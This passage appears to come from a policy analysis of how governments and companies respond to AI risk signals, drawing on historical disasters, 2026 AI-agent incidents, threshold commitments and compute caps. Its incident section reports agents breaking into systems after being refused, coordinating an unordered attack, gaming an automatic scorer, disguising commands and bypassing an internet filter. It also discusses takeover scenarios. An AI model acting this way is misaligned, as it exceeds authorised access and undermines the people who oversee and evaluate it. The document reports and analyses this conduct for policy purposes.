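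The framework's test is hard to pass, partly because it counts only hostility to AI development as success. A cyberattack that led every hospital and power company to fix its defences would fail the test, even though the next attack would do less harm. The test is reasonable for judging preparation for superintelligence, but harsh for judging whether governments respond to AI risks at all.

If Anyone Builds It uses COVID-19 to argue that even an enormous shock can fail to make governments restrict its possible cause. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Whether or not a leak started the pandemic, the possibility that one did seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers conduct. Yet by August 2025 such work continued largely unhindered around the world,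 though the United States was inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

A shock can also lead to forceful action against the wrong target. The attacks of 11 September 2001 transformed aviation security around the world, a closely related response. But the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that politicians who were ready could similarly turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence.

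### When accidents and slow evidence led to action

John Kingdon, the political scientist who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts have worked out, and the political mood. A window for change opens when the three come together, and a disaster can open it by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. Birkland, another political scientist, thought Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. He counts an event only if it is sudden, fairly rare, and actually or potentially harmful to a particular place or group, and if the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will get.

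Birkland's best-known example of a disaster that changed policy is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and polluted a long stretch of coast. According to *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed and substantially changed how the United States prevents and cleans up spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was also sudden and famous, but it had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

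Public attention does not guarantee action. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster, and AI companies would have the money and the motive to contain one. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law. When laws do pass, they often fund relief and neglect prevention, according to Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*.

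According to this research, problems can also reach the agenda without a sudden event. Kingdon listed indicators, meaning statistics that track a problem, as one way this happens, though he thought they often needed a push from an event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that public-health problems usually become known slowly, as such figures accumulate. If the figures rise fast enough, as case counts did for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, they can draw attention much as a disaster does. A single event also usually doesn't open a policy window by itself, and change more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. A series of modest AI incidents could therefore do more to prompt action than the small-steps argument allows, provided that people connect them.

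COVID-19 was a partial exception. It unfolded slowly, and DeLeo and colleagues found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the press discussed. But by early 2021 governments had not yet learned robust lessons from it for similar dangers.

The ozone layer is the standard example of gradual evidence that led to action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although nobody could yet point to a victim. Some of the evidence did come suddenly, in 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole, a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. But governments agreed to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs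 caused the hole.

### Which of these advantages AI has

The two successes had several features in common, and AI shares only some of them:

| What helped | Ozone layer | *Exxon Valdez* | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity with a known link to harm | Yes, less ozone lets in more ultraviolet light | Yes, oil on the coast | Partly, since nobody can convert test scores into danger |
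| Damage people can picture | Yes, after 1985 | Yes | Only from incidents, which people can blame on something else |
| A clear cause | Yes, after some dispute | Yes, one ship | Often disputed, and companies hold the records |
| An affordable alternative | Yes, other gases | Yes, safer ships and better clean-up plans | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes at the frontier, but others follow within months |
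| Proposals ready beforehand | Partly | Yes, after fourteen years of debate | Some |

Two successes and one disappointment are too few cases to show which features were essential. But Three Mile Island suggests that a dramatic accident isn't enough when the harm is hard to see and opinion is already divided into camps. An AI incident inside a computer network could easily resemble it in both respects.

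The largest difference from the ozone case is probably that frontier AI has no cheap substitute. Refrigerator owners hardly noticed the change of gas, and chemical companies could sell the replacements. Under a limit on frontier AI, people could keep the systems they already use, but nothing would replace the medicines, profits and military power that governments and companies expect from better ones.

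AI's measurements could be easier to improve. Ozone figures were persuasive because scientists could say how a given loss would affect people. Nobody can yet say what time horizon should worry a government. Until researchers can connect time horizons to effects on people, officials have little to compare a new figure with besides last month's, which makes small steps easy to overlook.

Both successes also took a long time. Governments took thirteen years to get from the first calculation about CFCs to a treaty. The U.S. Congress passed the oil law about 17 months after the spill, but it had been arguing over proposals for fourteen years. In the growth model of full automation, the pace of AI progress can rise more than tenfold in 17 months.

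## What governments and the public did after the events of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. Earlier warnings about AI had come mostly from laboratory tests and hypothetical cases, so these incidents tested whether people act on signs they can see. The test was mild because the known incidents did little lasting damage.

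### What happened and who knew

In June OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine as part of a test. One source was a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the model's access to some of the information it requested, and the model broke in. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records.

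The attack on Hugging Face in July was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in the attack. Cotra, one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected the agents to be trying to get the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. Most of the agents that attacked were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

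On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

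In the table, a response counts as binding only if a law or a public authority required the company to make it.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When government and public knew | First response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Government 10 September, public 24 September | Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September | No |
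| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | No |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some training | No |
| UK tests of GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September | Unclear | Government during the tests, public 28 September | The institute published its results | No |
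| OpenAI agent and the internet filter | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused other work | No |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within five days because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, and Anthropic's earliest incident took at least three months. OpenAI's disclosure in September took at most five days, which suggests that the summer's criticism had some effect.

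### Where the time went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November to trace the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. During those 29 days, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California.

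OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of old test and training runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with Australian MPs that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The Australian government then added its own delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, which is roughly a thirteenth of the time the agency took to shut down the portal.

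Officials rated the incident "low" in impact and told their minister that it had no regulatory implications. The rating was fair for the data lost, but an agent had broken in after being refused, and the people best placed to judge what that meant worked at Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute heard nothing until 19 September, nine days after the email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anybody had told it. The prime minister's office found out the same day. The public found out last, partly because of the government, whose security chief at the agency was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement.

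OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack began two weeks later. OpenAI had ample time to stop the test but did not understand what the signs meant. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with an outage caused by the agents in early July did not realise that agents were communicating.

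OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled.

### A near-takeover or a security failure

Christiano takes the most alarming view of the Hugging Face attack. According to Wiblin's introduction to the Hinton Lectures, Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. Agents that were supposed to be under test ended up in control of the computers running the test, though they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. In the first lecture, Christiano said that the events of recent months were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. He thinks companies should probably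 slow down now, while they build the means to stop later.

Cotra wrote at the end of August that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, agents had disguised which command they were running. They were trying to fool the scorer, but the same trick could fool a person. Cotra therefore doubts there will be another warning as clear as this one.

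Many people in computer security saw the breach as a more familiar kind of problem. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Willison calls the attack accidental. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on machines without an internet connection.

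OpenAI's findings support this view. The company had run its test without protections that its products already used. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's software and instructions, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Those protections alone would probably have made the attack much less likely. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

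A preventable accident can still mark a new stage if agents keep looking for gaps after the repair, and these agents did. They were back on the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system. The company also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one training run, which sometimes rewarded it, so the problem was more than a mistake in how engineers set up one test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

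The comparison with a takeover is much less certain. The agents were pursuing a test score, and some refused to take part in the attack because they judged it unethical. Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May and the agents were active until 19 July, so the investigators saw about a tenth of the period. METR had already asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

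If the attack was a security failure, companies need better barriers and faster reporting. If it was an early form of a takeover, they may also need to stop making the agents more capable until someone can control them. Most of what followed fits the view that it was a security failure.

### What the companies did

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. By late August it was calling the attack a "warning shot". It had locked away the research model most responsible and paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Under its new rules for the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is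 false.

The Hugging Face attack clearly caused much of this, though OpenAI said it was also responding to the abilities of the forthcoming Astra model. The attack also led to further disclosures. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to improving alignment.

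After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI made this costly decision without a request from any regulator.

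However, the shelved model's successor appeared within about two months. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was selling shares to the public for the first time.

Some people inside the companies wanted a longer slowdown. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the speed of AI development. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which cited the Hugging Face attack and the speed of recent progress. He proposed evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation.

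Altman agreed with the general aim and added that companies did not need to wait for new laws, or for an exemption from competition rules that might forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The essay quickly won support for a slower pace, but the leading companies were still releasing stronger models two months later.

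### What governments did

President Trump refused to slow development. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he presented AI as a race against China (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*). Vice President JD Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a Trojan horse". That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can often afford rules that would ruin smaller rivals. But it may also lead officials to give less weight to companies' warnings.

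On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It followed two weeks of public argument over Amodei's essay and, days earlier, OpenAI's second pause, so the events of the year very probably prompted it. But the companies had already said they would accept most of its terms.

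On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore can't have started the inquiry, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent. The inquiry looks like a stronger measure because the commission can demand documents and take companies to court.

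The same question about timing applies to state laws. Illinois's AI law was signed on 6 July, ten days before anybody outside the companies knew about the attack on Hugging Face. California's ordinary deadline for new bills is in February, so its AI bills of September probably also began before the summer, though legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session. Alabama was more clearly responding to the attack. In late August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the attack. A subpoena is binding, but it only requires a company to hand over information.

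Congress responded mainly with investigations and proposals. Representative Ted Lieu called for urgent passage of the AI Kill Switch Bill, which has supporters in both parties and would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency (Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In October, the New York City Council heard sworn testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026). Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

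On 21 September, more than 20 countries backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Four days later, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could shorten response time because each government could ask the other about an incident without first arranging a meeting. The channel does not cover how fast either country should develop AI.

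### Australia

Australia responded more fully than any other government, but its response also shows how hard it is to tell what an event caused. The country's AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 and its Office of AI in July. Parliament set up a committee on AI in August, a month before the government learned of the Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) describes a government that was already promoting AI safeguards and used the breach to strengthen its case.

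The breach led directly to a taskforce and a rapid review, and it changed what the parliamentary committee asked for. In a letter of 12 October, the committee cited the breach and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia. That would give the government bargaining power, since AI companies were considering training models there.

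On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and promised an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. This was quick for a government, but the review's wording is tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI incidents and to consider options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government did not publish the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the published review creates no new duty and sets no date for one to start.

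The Australian government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027, more than six months after the June breach, and parliament would then still have to debate and vote on it. OpenAI faces no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

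### What the public wanted

In an AP-NORC poll from the autumn, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

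In another October poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The gap roughly matches what people had seen that year, since break-ins had been in the news and the risk of extinction was still an argument about where they might lead.

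These polls came after the summer, so on their own they can't show how much the incidents changed people's minds. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of their job or their electricity bill. People were already worried about job losses before 2026, and the AP-NORC respondents supported protecting workers about as strongly as human control. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections.

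In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A politician could cite these results to support either slowing AI development or speeding it up.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, treats his post as a reaction to a mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. If so, he was responding to what AI could do rather than anything it had done wrong.

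After five months of incidents, a warning from Wang, the head of AI at Meta, mostly drew demands from people who already wanted action. Representative Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress could not wait until 2027, and Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had neither said Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. Scientists still disagreed in public about whether the danger existed, and the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there was no risk of superintelligence at all.

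### Fast, but mostly voluntary

An optimist can fairly say that people saw the signs and acted on them within weeks, without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI announced its first training pause 29 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its rivals searched their own records and disclosed what they found. A national government promised a new regulator within two months of an email about a statistics website. The incidents also did little harm, so the modest response is not evidence that governments would ignore something worse.

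The response can also be read less hopefully, given what the incidents revealed. Hundreds of agents had organised an attack that nobody ordered, and the company running them did not notice for more than a week. By the end of November, no government was known to have restricted the training of a frontier model because of this. Companies decided for themselves when to pause and when to resume. They were also reacting to several things, including Astra's hacking ability and protests by their own staff, so it is uncertain whether the incidents alone would have led to any pause.

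The second reading seems more accurate for governments, and the first for companies. Speed depended mostly on who already had the power to act. OpenAI could halt its own training at once. Alabama's attorney general could send a subpoena in five weeks because the law already allowed it, while Australia first had to decide what powers it wanted.

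## Whether checkpoints can be set up in advance

A government that had decided which powers to use before the Medicare breach could have used them as soon as OpenAI's email arrived. One way to do this is to make a threshold commitment, which specifies a capability, a test for it and the action that follows if a system passes. For example, a government might announce that once any AI system completes 40-hour research tasks half the time, its developer must stop training stronger systems until outsiders have reviewed its safeguards.

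Committing in advance deals with the small-steps problem because people choose the threshold before they get used to gradual increases. A rise in the time horizon from 39 hours to 41 is no more alarming than the rise from 37 to 39, but it is a reason to act if it crosses the threshold they committed to.

### How early the trigger must come

Because responding takes time, the action has to start at a lower level than the dangerous one. Call that lower level the trigger. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months and the response takes *R* months, the horizon doubles R/d times during the response, so

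trigger = dangerous level / 2^(R/d)

Published estimates of the doubling time range from seven months, for the period since 2019, to 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows how many times lower than the dangerous level the trigger has to be:

| Response | Time needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own training run | 1 week | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
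| A regulator uses powers it already has | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| A government agrees on new measures and applies them | 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| A legislature passes a new law and sets up an agency | 24 months | 11 | 64 | about 300 |

Suppose officials decided that a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, was dangerous. If they needed a year to respond, they would have to start when the horizon reached 49 hours on the slowest trend, 20 hours on the middle one and 9 hours on the fastest. In early 2026, frontier systems passed 9 hours, so on the fastest trend they would already be late.

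The response time also has to include any wait for the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. With a four-month doubling time, a system that was just below the trigger at one test could be at 2.8 times the trigger by the next. Including that wait would raise the margin for a twelve-month response from 8 times to 23 times.

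Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, either. If officials set it four times too high, they lose two doublings, which is eight of their twelve months on the middle trend. Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic (2026) says its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence.

The formula assumes steady growth, so acceleration makes a fixed margin too small. If the first doubling after the trigger took four months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, the three doublings in an eightfold margin would take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, giving a government that had counted on twelve months just over nine. It would need a 28-fold margin to get twelve. No margin would give it 18 months, because the doubling times add up to at most 16, so it would have to start responding before the acceleration began. A commitment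 could allow for some of the acceleration by fixing the response time and recalculating the trigger as the trend changes. But people can only estimate a doubling time after the growth has happened, so they should assume that the next one will be shorter.

Wide margins cause false alarms. A trigger at a seventeenth of the dangerous level restricts systems that are far from dangerous, and if progress then slows, the restriction will look like a mistake. Governments can limit the harm from false alarms by attaching modest actions to low triggers, such as drafting a law or training inspectors, and reserving a halt for high ones. They can also prepare to respond faster. On the middle trend, cutting the response time from twelve months to three shrinks the margin from a factor of 8 to 1.7, so they could wait for much better evidence.

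### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first company policy built on such commitments in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If the safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level, the company would pause. The policy allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

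The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It also dropped the fixed tests, because Anthropic's best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Anthropic would instead argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. An early ability of AI to copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger only more testing, rather than stricter safeguards as before, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability was less dangerous than it first thought. That may have been right, but a company whose standards were slipping would say the same.

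Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay would last only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

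The same version removed the lower of two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The remaining threshold is the ability to double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024, so the policy no longer gives outsiders the earlier warning. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold, but said that this was getting harder to establish and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had probably been working on such a large rewrite for much longer than two weeks, so the timing does not show that it removed the threshold to avoid crossing it.

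Even a careful measurement may not show whether a model has crossed the remaining threshold. METR's October estimate for Anthropic has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the critical value of 2. METR used a different baseline, so the comparison is loose, but people could dispute a result with an interval that wide whatever the baseline.

Williams and Freund were dismayed at first by Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy but later accepted it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about that than to retain a promise it would not fulfill. They add that a pledge to pause gives a company a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold. The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months that must cover internal models posing significant extra risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy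 v3*, Zvi reports that many people who follow the company closely take a harsher view and think it broke its commitments.

On either view, the pledge was weak because the company that stood to lose from a pause also wrote the rule, judged the evidence and could change the policy. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it did pause some training in August. But outsiders can't predict when it will pause again, so they can't treat its thresholds as checkpoints.

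### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's commitments held up better when tested by a dangerous model, partly because they required less. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

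According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model at the High level in computer security can either develop working attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had concluded the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI released it broadly, with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes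 as much stronger.

OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that the other safeguards could disrupt customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, by flagging it as misuse. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, and a task run by another company's software through OpenAI's interface would stop.

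The threshold therefore helped prompt OpenAI to disclose its suspicion within a day and accept some inconvenience to its customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for tighter monitoring and containment during training. But the threshold does not keep a Critical model off the market. The framework calls for enough safeguards, and a group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

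Just under seven months passed between the two levels. That gave OpenAI plenty of time to tighten its own controls. But a government that needed a year to act would have been about five months late, even if it had started on the day OpenAI announced the High level.

By August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, because its models were approaching or reaching limits that mostly dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Both companies revised their rules around the time the rules began to matter, though a rewrite can make rules stricter, and OpenAI was adding monitoring at the same time. A public commitment would be harder to revise if only a legislature could change it.

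### Limits on pace and computing power

Governments could bind every company at once, which would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, at least within one country. Chan and colleagues suggest making continued development conditional on adequate safeguards or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Ord lists similar options, including monthly speed limits, enforced pauses at stated levels of capability and bans on some ways of using AI to improve AI.

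A speed limit would remove the main weakness of a fixed margin. If time horizons could legally grow by no more than 19% a month, doubling would take at least about four months, and an eightfold margin would leave at least about a year. An enforced pause is simpler. Pausing for three months at each of two levels would add six months, however fast progress is in between, and would let outsiders study each system before its successor exists.

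How well either works depends on what companies have to stop doing. If they halted training runs for six months but kept finding better methods at the usual rate, the next system could have a horizon 2.8 times as long as the last one's, assuming a four-month doubling time. A limit that covered only released models would be weaker still, because companies could keep improving the ones they use internally.

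Both measures also need a test that would stand up in court, because a company facing an expensive pause would have a strong reason to dispute the result. Neither time horizons nor benchmark scores are yet dependable enough for the strongest systems, and according to Anthropic's policy, AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would limit computing power instead, because people can count it. He proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into an AI system and a limit on how fast the system may run. Since few companies design or manufacture the necessary chips, and only one makes the machines that etch them, governments would have few places to inspect. The chips themselves could enforce part of the agreement, with security features like those in modern phones:

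- **Location.** A chip replies to a signed message from a known station. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because light can't travel further than that and back in the time.
- **Licences.** A chip performs a set amount of work and then needs new permission, so the authorities can turn a model off by withholding it.
- **Connections.** A chip links only to approved chips, which limits the size of the cluster that anyone can build.
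- **Proof of training.** The hardware produces a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing power behind a model.

A cap on computing power would become less effective as software improved. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the starting rate in the growth model of full automation, developers could do about six times as much with the same computation after a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction could start a new political fight. The limit on running speed may matter more in an intelligence explosion, because it would restrict how much research the AI systems could do.

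### Rival states and hidden projects

A country that limited only its own companies would face Anthropic's problem on a larger scale, because its rivals could carry on. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify compliance before they negotiate an agreement. If the verification tools took three years to build and the danger was one year away, even if two governments wanted a deal, neither could check in time that the other was keeping it.

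*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, describes what such a deal might achieve. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. They use the time to work on alignment and to spread the technology's power more widely. Even this slower path would be extremely disruptive. By the mid-2030s, the economy would be growing by about 100% a year, and just 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs.

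Slow progress could be easier to police than a complete halt. A secret project with 100,000 chips might overtake everyone in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, but it would probably gain little on countries that were still improving their systems openly. Getting the two governments to agree is the larger difficulty.

### Legitimacy, favouritism and missed warnings

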